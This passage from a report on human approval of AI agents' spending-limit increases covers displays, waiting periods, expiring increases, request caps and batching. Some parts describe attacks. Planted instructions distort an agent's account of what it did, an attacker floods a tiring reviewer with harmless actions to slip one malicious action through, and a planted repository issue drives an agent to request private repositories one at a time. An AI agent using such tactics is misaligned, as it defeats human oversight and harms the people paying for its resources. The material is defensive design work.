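The approver should not rely on the agent's own summary of past increases. The agent may no longer have the earlier approvals in its context. If someone planted instructions in a document it read, as in the invoice case, those instructions can also affect how it describes what it did. Even without an attacker, a model working to complete a task may write a justification that focuses on the task and omits the eleven previous increases.

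For this reason Hossain and colleagues built their display on a recorder that stores the calls an agent makes, with their details and effects, and never uses the agent's description of them. They assume an attacker who can control what the agent reads but can't alter the user's policy, the recorder or the software that carries out approved actions. For limits, the equivalent source is the system that enforces the limit, since it must have applied every value the limit has had. The agent's explanation of why it needs a higher limit can still appear on the screen, marked as the agent's own.

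The researchers also tested, without volunteers, how well their monitoring software found violations. It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe cases, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6, and it raised 5 false alarms in 120 harmless cases. When they removed its memory of earlier events, its detection of violations that depended on those events fell from 86 percent to 20 percent. When they gave it incomplete records, detection fell to 64 percent. They then let the software block every action it flagged or could not assess. The number of runs in which an agent did something forbidden fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small open model and from 58 to 7 for another, but each model completed four fewer harmless tasks.

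Tracking a limit is far easier than tracing which file came from which, because the software only has to store dated numbers and divide them. Gaps in the record are the more likely problem. If the log begins in March 2026, the screen should display "at least 8 increases, earlier history missing". Showing only "8", with March's limit as the baseline, would make the agent look newer and cheaper than it is. Hossain and colleagues likewise keep "unknown" as a separate answer rather than counting missing evidence as safe.

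They warn that a composed statement is one more thing people have to trust. A confidently stated but wrong "1.2 times the original" could do more damage than no figure, so they propose linking each claim to the events behind it. In a limit display, selecting the multiple would open the list of dated increases. The approval should also apply only to the amount on the screen. If the request changes from $8,916 to $12,000 after the approver has read it, the software must ask for approval again.

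### A number, a line or a threshold

The history could also appear as a chart, and the type of chart may affect how people respond. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu et al., *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) examines how to use climate data to convey a change so gradual that people hardly notice it.

In the manuscript of *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues describe a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Of the 766 people in the main analysis, about half saw a chart of average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The others saw a chart showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the charts in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both. On a scale from 1 to 10, people rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 after seeing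 the freeze chart and 6.6 after seeing the temperature chart. Adding a trend line to the temperature chart did not remove the difference. When the charts used records from real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 for the freeze chart and 6.7 for the temperature chart.

The researchers ran a second experiment, with 392 people, to look for the cause. They asked whether the data contained a sudden break from the usual pattern, and 73 percent of those shown the freeze chart said yes, compared with 56 percent of those shown the temperature chart. Neither chart showed a break, because the data had changed at a constant rate throughout. The researchers call the perceived break an illusion, and people who saw one also rated the impact higher. Unlike the jar-of-pennies result, this finding came from preregistered studies and held up when the same team repeated it.

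For an agent's limit, the equivalent of the freeze chart is a row of months marked "below" or "above" a review level. With the level at $3,000, the example has seven months below, from November 2025 to May 2026, and six above. Liu and colleagues similarly advise climate communicators to define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions. The illusion is a good reason to choose the review level before the limit starts to climb, so that crossing it has a meaning of its own. A level picked afterwards only makes steady growth look abrupt.

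The benefit may well be smaller for limits. Winter temperatures vary from year to year, and in the study's statistical model that variation obscures the gradual trend. A limit that rises by 20 percent a month has no such noise, and its rise from $1,000 to $8,916 is hard to miss on a chart that begins at the original baseline. The marked row also hides magnitude, since $3,100 and $30,000 both count as "above". Participants rated impact after a single look, and they were not asked to make any decisions, let alone refuse a colleague's request every month for a year. The study supports showing a threshold alongside the cumulative multiple, but not in place of it.

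### A record of approvals as a precedent

The main objection to the display is that it may encourage the approvals it is meant to restrain. An approver who sees a list of eleven increases, each with a name beside it, may conclude that the limit is out of control, but may equally conclude that a 20 percent increase every month is normal. If Ortiz's name is beside nine of them, refusing the twelfth request invites the question of why Ortiz approved the others. A new approver may assume that the two colleagues listed examined the earlier requests, even if neither did.

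The projection could backfire too. Next to $79,500, a request for $8,916 looks modest.

No experiment settles how strong these effects are. The volunteers in the ledger study saw what an agent had done, not what other people had approved, so their results don't bear on this question. The objection still affects the layout. The original baseline and the multiple can go directly above the buttons, with names and dates one click away for anyone who wants to ask Lindqvist what happened in April. The screen should not display a streak such as "11 of 11 approved", which encourages approval but adds no information beyond the number of increases. It would also help if the log recorded what each earlier approver saw, because eleven increases approved without the original limit on screen are a much weaker precedent than eleven considered decisions.

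Some proposals would let an agent act with less supervision once people have approved nearly all of its requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a survey of practice, cites an article by a practitioner, Priya C, that suggests widening an agent's authority when people approve roughly 95 percent of its proposals unchanged. Applied to limits, this could mean that the software grants further increases by itself after people have approved nearly all earlier ones.

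Jarmak points out that the article offers no measurement to support the 95 percent threshold. Claude Code users approve ordinary permission prompts so readily that the average user's record would already pass it. An agent that proposed only dangerous commands would also score about 95 percent if its approvers were like Anthropic's testers after fifty prompts. Scores also rise as approvers tire, so the worst-supervised agents would be among the first to earn more freedom.

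Jarmak makes the general point that approval can reflect how reviewers behave under queue pressure as well as the quality of the system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) states that if approvals are a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than the policy states. Its list of evidence for effective approval therefore includes how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them the resources and consequences involved.

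A short history is also weak evidence. If an agent's first twelve requests were all approved, the true approval rate could still be as low as 78 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate below 95 percent would take 59 approvals without a refusal, or almost five years at one request a month. Changing the model or its instructions in that time would weaken the record further, because the earlier requests came from a different configuration.

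As a remedy, Jarmak proposes judging each kind of action separately and recording not only approvals but also what the reviewer changed, how the action turned out, and whether anyone later reversed it. Rejected and expired requests have to stay in the count. If unmodified approvals and reversals are both rising, the agent should not get more authority. For limit requests, a useful outcome to record would be whether the agent used the last increase and what it produced with it. An approver who keeps cutting a requested $1,500 to $1,200 has a 100 percent approval rate, but automatic approval would grant the full $1,500 every time.

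Jarmak would also permanently require a person to authorize certain actions each time, however good the agent's record. Large limit increases arguably belong among them, because the record always comes from a lower limit. Eleven well-spent increases show how the agent performs with up to $7,430 a month, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do with $79,500.

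## Waiting periods between increases, and increases that expire

An approver who sees that an agent already has 7.4 times its original limit can still approve the next increase, and another ten minutes later. A waiting period prevents the second approval even if nobody reads the screen.

### Three kinds of wait

A minimum gap is meant to slow a limit's growth by requiring a wait, say 30 days, between one increase and the next. Each increase takes effect as soon as the approver grants it, and the software then blocks further increases until the gap is over.

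A delayed increase takes effect some time after approval, so that other people can object first. Blockchain developers call this a timelock. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock* enforces a minimum delay between scheduling a privileged change and carrying it out, and has a separate role for someone who can cancel it. Hyperlane's *Govern with timelocks* recommends timelocks for changes that are important but rarely urgent. For an agent's limit, whoever pays the bill probably has the most reason to object. The software has to notify that person and let them cancel, and the delay has to include some of their working hours, which a 24-hour delay starting on Friday evening would not.

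A delay with confirmation requires the approver to approve the increase again after the wait, which gives them a chance to reconsider. If they don't confirm it, the increase lapses, whereas with a delay alone it goes through unless someone objects. Confirmation adds a second decision to every increase, so an approver with 600 requests a year would make up to 1,200 decisions. Two independent reviews, each with the 13.6 percent catch rate of Anthropic's testers, would catch only about 25 percent of bad requests. Two reviews of the same screen by the same person, a day apart, would probably catch fewer.

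A delay alone does not slow growth. With a one-day delay, someone could file twelve requests on Monday, and all twelve increases would take effect on Tuesday. The software also has to refuse a new request while another is pending, as Anthropic's does.

### How far a limit can climb

Suppose the limit starts at L₀, each approval raises it by at most a fraction s, and at least T days must pass between increases. The first increase can come on day 0, the next on day T, and so on. By day t there can have been at most floor(t/T) + 1 increases, where "floor" means rounding down, so the limit is at most

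L₀ × (1 + s)^(floor(t/T) + 1)

A tenfold rise at 20 percent a step takes 13 approvals, with 12 waiting periods between them. The rise therefore takes at least 84 days if each waiting period is 7 days, and at least 360 days if each is 30 days. If the agent must also wait one period before its first increase, the minimums are 91 and 390 days.

| Minimum gap | Earliest doubling | Earliest tenfold rise | Highest multiple after 365 days |
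|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | day 21 | day 84 | about 15,700 |
| 30 days | day 90 | day 360 | 10.7 |
| 90 days | day 270 | day 1,080 | 2.5 |
| 122 days | day 366 | day 1,464 | 1.7 |

A one-week waiting period still allows 53 increases in a year, enough to raise a limit of $1,000 a month to more than $15 million. Somebody would refuse an increase long before then, but not because of the waiting period. A 30-day waiting period would have barely changed the running example, because its increases were already a month apart.

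So a gap delays the ratchet but does not stop it. The delay still helps, because a limit that takes at least 84 days to grow tenfold will show up on two or three monthly bills along the way, whereas thirteen approvals in one afternoon could raise it as much before any bill showed the change. The bound also depends on s. If one approval can multiply the limit by ten, the gap does not delay that increase, so a minimum gap must be combined with a limit on the size of each step.

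### Increases that expire

Unlike a waiting period, expiry lowers a limit without anyone acting. Using both can also cap the limit. If each increase lasts E days and increases are at least T days apart, at most E/T of them, rounded up, can be in force at once. For example, if increases last 90 days and are at least 30 days apart, no more than three can overlap. If each raises the limit by 20 percent, the limit can't exceed 1.73 times the original baseline (1.2^3), however many requests the approver grants.

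Expiring increases work only if the software correctly calculates the limit to return to. Say the limit goes from $1,000 to $1,200 in January and to $1,440 in February, each time for 90 days. Software that restores the limit in force before each increase would set it to $1,200 when the February increase ends in May, even though the January increase already ended in April. Recalculating from the original baseline avoids this error.

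The bound also disappears once approvers renew increases routinely. An agent with twelve separate 90-day increases needs about four renewals a month on top of its monthly request, so the approver makes five decisions instead of one. Fifty such agents would require 250 decisions a month. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that requiring reauthorization too often causes fatigue and leads to broad "remember my approval" grants, while requiring it too rarely leaves authority in place after the reason for it has gone.

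A renewal is also easier to approve than an increase because it looks like no change. The screen would show $8,916 now and $8,916 requested, a rise of 0 percent. It would be better to compare the request with the limit that would apply if the approver did nothing. If all the increases lapse together, the approver is choosing between $8,916 and $1,000, and the screen should show both figures.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every permission an expiry time, so long-lived authority has to be renewed repeatedly, and each renewal appears in the audit record. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) grants extra permissions as short leases and treats repeated use as a reason to review a permission, not as proof that it should be permanent. However, *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found mechanisms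 for granting and checking agents' permissions but almost none for making them expire.

When an increase expires, the agent can stop without warning. If a monthly limit drops from $8,916 to $1,000 after the agent has spent $5,000 that month, the agent halts at once. An approval system would prevent most of these stops by ending increases on the first of the month, when the spending count restarts, and notifying the approver a week ahead.

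### Britain's rule for gamblers

Online gambling companies in Britain must let customers cap their own spending. Since 31 October 2025, a rule set out in the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* response has required customers who want a higher limit to wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the request. If the customer does nothing, the old limit stays. A lower limit takes effect immediately unless a technical failure prevents it.

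A waiting period suits increases to an agent's limit but not decreases, because a company that wants to cut an agent's spending shouldn't have to wait. Google Cloud, by contrast, puts checks on quota decreases. A proposed blockchain standard, *ERC-XXXX Time-Delayed Access Control*, lets the designer set separate delays for granting and revoking authority.

Some respondents wanted a longer wait. The Commission replied that 24 hours leaves enough time for reflection, and that a much longer wait might lead customers to avoid setting limits or to remove them. It did not cite a trial to support the 24-hour wait.

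Others pointed out that customers could evade the wait by setting a new limit over a different period. The Commission responded by treating any such change, and the removal of a limit, as an increase, with the most restrictive limit applying in the meantime. The Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* gives an example of the most restrictive limit applying: someone with limits of £10 a day and £100 a week can deposit only £70 a week. An agent's limit has the same loophole, because changing $1,000 a month to $1,000 a week more than quadruples the allowance while the dollar amount stays the same.

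The Behavioural Insights Team's *Gambling support via financial services firms* (2024) found another loophole in a British bank's spending limit. A customer who had spent £30 of a £40 limit and then raised the limit to £50 could spend another £50, because the app did not count the £30 already spent. Software for agents should count the month's earlier spending against the new limit.

The rule fits approvers imperfectly. A gambler requests and confirms the increase alone, possibly in the middle of a losing streak, and a day's wait gives the excitement time to pass. An approver of agents' requests is more likely to be bored or busy than excited, and won't learn where the limit began or what the agent has done with the money by waiting a day.

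### What trials with gamblers show

According to the Behavioural Insights Team, there is minimal evidence on new features of gambling tools, such as personalised cooling-off periods. Most banks it examined made customers wait 48 to 72 hours after switching off a gambling block, but it found no robust evidence on which length works best. Its follow-up experiment, *Can spending limits in a banking app support safer gambling?* (2023), tested different versions of a bank's tools on 6,049 gamblers. Every version had a 48-hour wait, so the experiment couldn't compare waiting periods.

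A Finnish trial has the same limitation, since it varied whether and when the site prompted players to set a limit, not the wait. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) followed 4,328 online slot players for 90 days on a site where increases took seven days and decreases were immediate. Of the players who had set a limit, 399, about a third, raised or removed it. Only 74 lowered a limit without also raising or removing one. Limits can evidently move mostly upwards even when only increases are delayed, although nobody knows how many more players would have raised theirs without the wait.

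*The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) examined a gambling operator's introduction of a compulsory 60-minute break after a customer's tenth deposit of the day. The share of these customers who made no further deposit that day rose from 27 to 68 percent. The study compared the 27 days before the change with the 27 days after and was not a randomized trial. Part of the rise is also automatic, because a customer who made the tenth deposit after 11 p.m. could not deposit again before midnight. The next day, 59 percent deposited money, compared with 58 percent before the change. The break seems to have interrupted a spree without changing what people did afterwards. An agent's need for money is usually steadier than a gambler's urge, so most limit requests would still stand when the wait ended.

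Short breaks had less effect. In a Norwegian experiment with 21,129 gamblers that Auer and Griffiths summarise, the median player returned less than two minutes after the end of a 90-second or five-minute break, and more than six minutes after the end of a 15-minute break. In a laboratory study of 141 students, an eight-minute break increased the craving to gamble.

### Forced pauses and AI advice

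Experiments with AI advice use waits of seconds rather than days, but they measure whether people judge better afterwards. In the best-known one, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), people chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to cut carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Three designs tried to make people think before accepting the advice, and one of these made people wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people using these designs followed it 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people who got the advice and an explanation straight away.

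The three designs did not differ significantly, so the result is not specific to waiting. On the same questions, people using these designs picked the right ingredient only 27 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people without any AI advice.

Later work suggests that the effect of a wait depends on what people can look at during it. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people answered 30 science questions, saw an AI's answer to each, and then decided whether to change their own. When someone's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10, a forced 10-second pause after the AI's answer appeared made them less likely to follow wrong advice. When trust was below 5, a 10-second "AI is thinking" message before the answer did not make people more likely to accept good advice. This is not a clean test of timing, because the two waits were meant to correct opposite mistakes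 and each group had only about 30 people.

A wait before an answer may even raise trust. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start replying. The 2-second group rated the answers less thoughtful and less useful than the other groups did, and participants often interpreted the longer waits as deliberation. An approval screen that shows a progress bar before each request could make the approver think the software has checked something.

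Forced thinking also doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. Giving people enough time does seem to help, though that is different from making them wait. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), participants with enough time evaluated sources better than those who had to hurry.

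For limit requests, the most defensible waiting period is a pause of about ten seconds, with the request and its history on screen and the approve button disabled. At 600 requests a year, this would take the approver 100 minutes. The pause may become less effective with repetition. Srinivasan and Thomason found that showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong, a different intervention, helped less when done every time than when done only at moments of high trust. None of these experiments tested a wait of a day or a week, which takes the request off the screen and relies on the approver to look at it afresh later.

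### Urgent work, exceptions and larger requests

An obvious drawback of a cooldown is that it stops useful work. In the running example, the twelfth request arrives on 24 November, when the agent has already spent 98 percent of the month's money. A seven-day delay would end on 1 December, when the agent gets a new month's allowance anyway, so the increase would come too late for the work that prompted it.

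Much of this problem comes from requesting the increase late. The agent spends $7,281 in 24 days, which is about $303 a day, or $2,124 a week. If the software filed the request when $2,124 was left, with about 71 percent of the limit spent, the delay would end just as the money ran out. But early requests rely on a forecast, so some will turn out to be unnecessary.

Most companies will want an emergency exception because some needs can't be foreseen, but people may then use it routinely. In Norwegian health care, staff can authorize themselves to open a patient's record in an emergency without going through the normal procedure. According to a study cited in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, 12,298 staff, about 45 percent of users, opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records this way. Some of that access may have been justified,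 but a route used for half of all records is no longer an exception. An emergency increase for an agent could be small, last a day or two and go automatically to a second person for review. If more than a few percent of increases are made this way, the ordinary wait is probably too long.

Waiting also encourages larger requests. Someone who expects to need $2,000 a month, and can ask only once every 30 days, has a good reason to ask for it all now instead of $1,200. They may also set a new agent's starting limit too high to avoid the wait, which keeps the cumulative multiple low. In the Behavioural Insights Team's eight interviews with gamblers, some were similarly put off by long cooling-off periods because they might want to change their limit later.

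A designer can remove the advantage of asking for more by making the delay grow with the request. If a 20 percent increase waits D days, an increase by a fraction r would wait

D × ln(1 + r) / ln 1.2

With D at seven days and only one request pending at a time, doubling a limit takes about 27 days and raising it tenfold takes about 88, whether the requester asks for the whole amount at once or in pieces. An agent with a good reason to need ten times its limit next week can't wait 88 days, so someone would still need the authority to shorten the delay, preferably someone other than the person who approves ordinary requests.

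## Limiting the number of requests and deciding them in batches

A waiting period slows each agent, but an approver responsible for fifty agents can still get 600 requests a year. A request cap reduces how many reach the approver, and batching lets the approver decide the rest in fewer sittings.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

It seems obvious that a human who reviews more of an agent's actions makes the agent safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation in which this stops being true. A program called a guard gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer, who gets worse as reviews pile up. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

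r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before any decline sets in. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th on.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 hand-labelled actions, 83 of them dangerous, to find what share of actions the guard should send to the reviewer.

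| Capacity C | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When C = 25 and the guard sends every action for review, nearly half of the reviews happen after the reviewer's catch rate has fallen to 20 percent. Sending only 64 percent of the actions works better, even though the guard then runs some dangerous actions without review.

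These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed. Turan did not test real reviewers but names a study of them as the next step. The assumption that a fresh reviewer misses nothing is also optimistic, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session.

In Turan's model, an action runs if the guard doesn't send it to the reviewer, so sending too few actions lets more dangerous ones run. A cap on limit requests avoids this problem as long as the software never grants requests over the cap by itself. The limit stays where it is when a request doesn't reach the approver, so a strict cap stalls work but doesn't allow unreviewed increases.

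Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to tire the reviewer. If the guard sends 88 percent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. If it sends 26 percent, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance of approval rises above zero. An agent following planted instructions could do the same with trivial requests for limit increases, unless a cap stops it from filing so many.

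### What long batches do to real reviewers

Radiologists who read screening mammograms do something like batch approval. They work through long series of images, and only about one woman in a hundred has cancer. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Over the course of 200 women's mammograms read without a break of 20 minutes or more, the cancer detection rate did not change. The share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.7 to 3.2 percent, which meant fewer false alarms, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

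In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. In their model, the share of cancers that a radiologist flagged fell slightly over a batch, from 88.6 percent at the tenth image to 86.9 percent at the hundredth and 82.4 percent at the three-hundredth. These figures exclude cancers missed by both radiologists who read a woman's images.

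Neither result looks much like Turan's curve, which falls by 80 points within 40 reviews. That steep curve may describe people who click through permission prompts. But trained people who set their own pace, take breaks when they like and feel responsible for each miss can apparently get through long batches with little or no decline in performance. Approvers of limit requests probably fall in between, and they usually have neither a radiologist's training nor a second reader.

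In both countries the radiologists became less willing to recall women as a batch went on. In England this did no measurable harm, because the radiologists there were overly cautious at the start and recalled many healthy women. An approver who starts a session by granting 97 percent of requests doesn't have that excess caution to lose.

A company therefore can't copy a safe number of requests from a simulation or a hospital. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, risk level and period. It also recommends tracking how long requests wait, how many the reviewer approves per hour and how long each one stays open on the screen. If requests stay open for less and less time while the queue grows, the maximum is too high.

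### Fixed caps and refilling allowances

The simplest cap is a fixed number of requests per calendar month, say 25 for one approver. But agents can file 25 requests on 31 March and another 25 on 1 April, so the approver gets 50 in two days.

A token bucket prevents this. (The name has nothing to do with the tokens that language models process.) The bucket holds at most b permissions to file a request. Each request uses one, and new ones arrive at a steady rate of q per day until the bucket is full. In any stretch of t days, the number of requests can't exceed

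b + q × t

With a bucket capacity of b = 5 and a refill of 25 per 30 days, at most 6 requests can arrive in any two days and at most 30 in any 30 days. This still leaves room for a week when several agents reach their limits at once.

The refill rate has to match the time the approver actually has. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that review AI output, tracks the backlog from one period to the next as

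Q(next) = max(0, Q + A − K)

where Q is the review time that the backlog still needs, A is the time that new submissions need, and K is the time available. Suppose an approver has five hours a month for limit requests and spends five minutes on each, which makes room for 60. If 70 arrive every month, the backlog grows by 50 minutes a month, and after six months it amounts to a full month's work. An approver in that position will either fall further behind or start to skim.

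Each agent needs its own smaller cap on requests in addition to the approver's overall cap. If fifty agents share only the overall cap, one faulty agent could use up the month's requests in an hour and block the other 49 from filing any. A cap per agent also slows ratcheting. An agent that can file only four requests a year, each for an increase of at most 20 percent, can only about double its limit in that time.

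An agent's cap on requests should include refused ones, because otherwise the agent can keep asking until an approver makes a mistake. If an approver refuses a bad request nine times in ten, an agent with three attempts a month gets at least one approval with probability 1 − 0.9^3, or 27 percent. With twelve attempts the probability is 72 percent, and with unlimited attempts approval is nearly certain. This assumes the attempts are independent, which is doubtful, since an approver may remember the last refusal or may give in to get rid of the agent. Counting refusals also penalises an honest request that merely left something out. The approver could instead return such a request with a question, and the corrected version would not count as another attempt.

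Designers also have to decide what the software does with a request that arrives after the cap is reached. It can hold the request until the allowance refills, which is fair but builds a queue. It can reject the request and make the agent file again later, which keeps the queue short but hides the demand, so the approver should at least see a count of rejected requests. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a third option, which is to let extra submissions into the queue if the submitter accepts a burden for each one. For limit increases, the burden might be a written case from the person who runs the agent, or the loss of two of next month's requests. This route also has limited capacity, and *Flow-by-Flow* warns that a second queue will form if too many people use it.

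### A price that rises with each request

Under a plain cap, the fifth request of the month counts no more heavily against the agent than the first. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, by Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, proposes counting later requests more heavily. It covers permissions, such as reading or changing a code repository, not money.

An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. Its owner also sets an outer boundary, and the agent can obtain more permissions inside that boundary without asking anyone, on leases of up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each extra permission uses up a budget by the minute while the agent holds it, and the budget refills like a token bucket. If the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its extra permissions. A request goes to the owner only when it lies inside the boundary and the budget can't support it.

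The price per minute is the product of three numbers. The first is the permission's power, for example 1 for reading and 3 for writing. The second rises as the agent gets closer to holding a forbidden combination of permissions. The third rises with repeated requests:

h = 1 + λ Σ 2^(−a/T)

The sum includes all earlier requests, even refused ones. Here a is a request's age, T is the half-life of its contribution, and λ is the weight of a new request. With λ = 0.25 and T = 30 minutes, a request made a moment ago adds 0.25 to h, and one made 30 minutes ago adds 0.125.

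In the proposal's illustrative example, an agent has to summarise the issues posted on a public repository. One issue contains planted instructions to collect the owner's private code and publish it. From minute 92, the agent requests read access to one private repository per minute. For the first request, h is 1.16, because two requests from an earlier task still count a little. For the eighth, h is 2.97, and everything the agent holds now uses 49.3 units of its budget a minute, up from 3.5. At minute 100, the budget can't support a ninth repository. The software sends that request to the owner and adds the next 21 to it, so the owner sees one request for 22 private repositories, although the task needs none. Soon after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to the eight repositories it had.

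This example comes from a short simulation with parameters chosen to show the mechanism, and no real owner saw the combined request. Grouping the requests still looks valuable, because a request for 22 repositories at once is hard to explain, while each one might have passed as routine in a separate prompt. But the agent had read access to eight private repositories before the owner heard anything, and a separate, absolute ban on combining private data with public writing prevented the leak.

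The same formula could apply to limit requests, with a half-life of 30 days instead of 30 minutes. In the long run, the multiplier would be 1.25 for an agent that asks once a month, 2.4 for one that asks weekly, and 11.7 for one that asks daily. The multiplier alone won't discourage an agent, because an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa acknowledge that the rising multiplier adds no guarantee beyond the budget's. Limit requests are fairly rare, so an ordinary token bucket that counts refusals would probably work nearly as well and be much easier to explain to the people who use it. The combined request is the part most worth copying.

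### One allowance for an agent and its sub-agents

Many agents can start sub-agents and give them part of the work. If each agent can file one request a month, an agent that starts nine sub-agents can get ten requests filed. Nine of them would come from agents that appear new, with small limits and no history. In the elastic design, the budget belongs to the owner's line of credentials, so sub-agents share their parent's budget and their requests raise the parent's prices.

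The limits themselves need the same treatment. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for agents with bounded resources, requires that total use by all the agents in a system never exceed the system's budget:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

where each c is one agent's use and B is the budget. The framework typically holds back 10 to 15 percent of B as a reserve and returns whatever finished agents did not spend to a shared pool. Suppose a team has $1,000, keeps $100 in reserve and gives $300 to each of three agents. If the first finishes after spending $220, the pool holds $180. A second agent that runs short can take $60 from it without a limit request, because the team's total has not changed. Only a request to raise the $1,000 has to reach a human. Pooling thus removes some requests altogether, which is better than making them wait.

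Keeping the total correct is harder than it looks from the formula. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a coordinating agent that is allowed to make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The software assumes that A failed without paying and returns A's payment to the coordinator, which lets B make a second one. Then A's original payment goes through. Each step looked correct, but the agents have made three payments with permission for two. The paper's remedy is to keep the money reserved until there is proof that the payment did or did not happen, however long that takes.

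Limit requests can go wrong the same way. Suppose a request expires on the agent's side after a week, and the agent files it again while the first copy is still on the approver's screen. The approver may grant both. If each request is for a 20% increase, a $1,000 limit then rises to $1,440 instead of $1,200. The software should remove the old request from the screen before it accepts a new one.

### Deciding requests together

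Batching by schedule lets the approver decide all the requests from a set period, such as the past week, in one sitting. With weekly batches, fifty requests a month interrupt the approver four or five times instead of up to fifty. Batching by agent puts all the requests from an agent and its sub-agents on one card. If an agent requests more money, processor hours and storage in the same month, the approver can see how it is growing, which they might miss on three separate cards. Batching by resource groups every request that draws on the same pool, such as a department's budget or a cluster of graphics processors, so that the approver can compare the total with what is available and decide which agents need it most.

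An agent can batch its requests in advance by asking once for all the limit increases a project will need. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes plan-level approval, in which one decision about a plan replaces a prompt at every step. The coding agent Devin, for example, pauses for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. A limit request could similarly set out what a three-month project will need each month. Claude Code users reject plans often enough to suggest that people at least engage with requests of this kind.

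In *Choice Bracketing*, Read, Loewenstein and Rabin (1999) distinguish broad bracketing, in which a person assesses the consequences of several choices together, from narrow bracketing, in which the person makes each choice in isolation. They argue that broad bracketing generally leads to better choices because it takes all the consequences into account, although narrower bracketing is sometimes superior. Suppose that fifty agents with limits of $2,000 a month each request 20 percent more. Someone bracketing broadly would consider the total increase of $20,000 a month, whereas someone bracketing narrowly would consider an extra $400 fifty times and might grant it every time.

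However, showing people everything on one screen doesn't necessarily make them bracket broadly. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) gave people decisions in two parts, with both parts visible at once and only their sum mattering. In one experiment, participants divided money between two strangers, and most split each part almost evenly. A broad bracketer could do better by giving each stranger a total of $14, with $14 to the first and $2 to the second in one part, then nothing and $12 in the other. Across three experiments, narrow bracketing best described 74 percent of participants and broad bracketing 13 percent. In follow-up experiments, prompting people to examine both parts led more of them to do so but had only a limited effect on their choices.

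These participants were dividing money and choosing investments, and adding up two parts is a different task from judging fifty requests from agents. Still, if most people fail to combine two numbers in front of them, a plain list of fifty requests will not make an approver think about the total. The software should add up the increases and show the total, such as "+$20,000 a month across 50 agents", at the top of the batch.

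Researchers don't yet know whether batching improves approval. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* lists a comparison of batched and individual requests among the studies still needed, and suggests measuring how often owners approve malicious requests and how long owners take to decide. The closest available evidence is the mammography research, which compares early and late cases within a batch rather than batches with single cases.

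### How batches go wrong

The most obvious danger of deciding requests in batches is an "approve all" button. A tired approver facing fifty requests will be tempted to press it, and the batch then gets less scrutiny than fifty separate prompts would have. Experience with permission prompts suggests that people do give in to this temptation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents' use of files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, which people accept because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

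Grouping works best when the requests have a common cause. All 22 repository requests came from the same planted instruction, so it was right to refuse them all together. A weekly batch can contain unrelated requests. If 49 are reasonable and one is bad, a single decision on the batch would either approve the bad one or refuse the other 49, so the approver needs to be able to decide each request separately after seeing the total.

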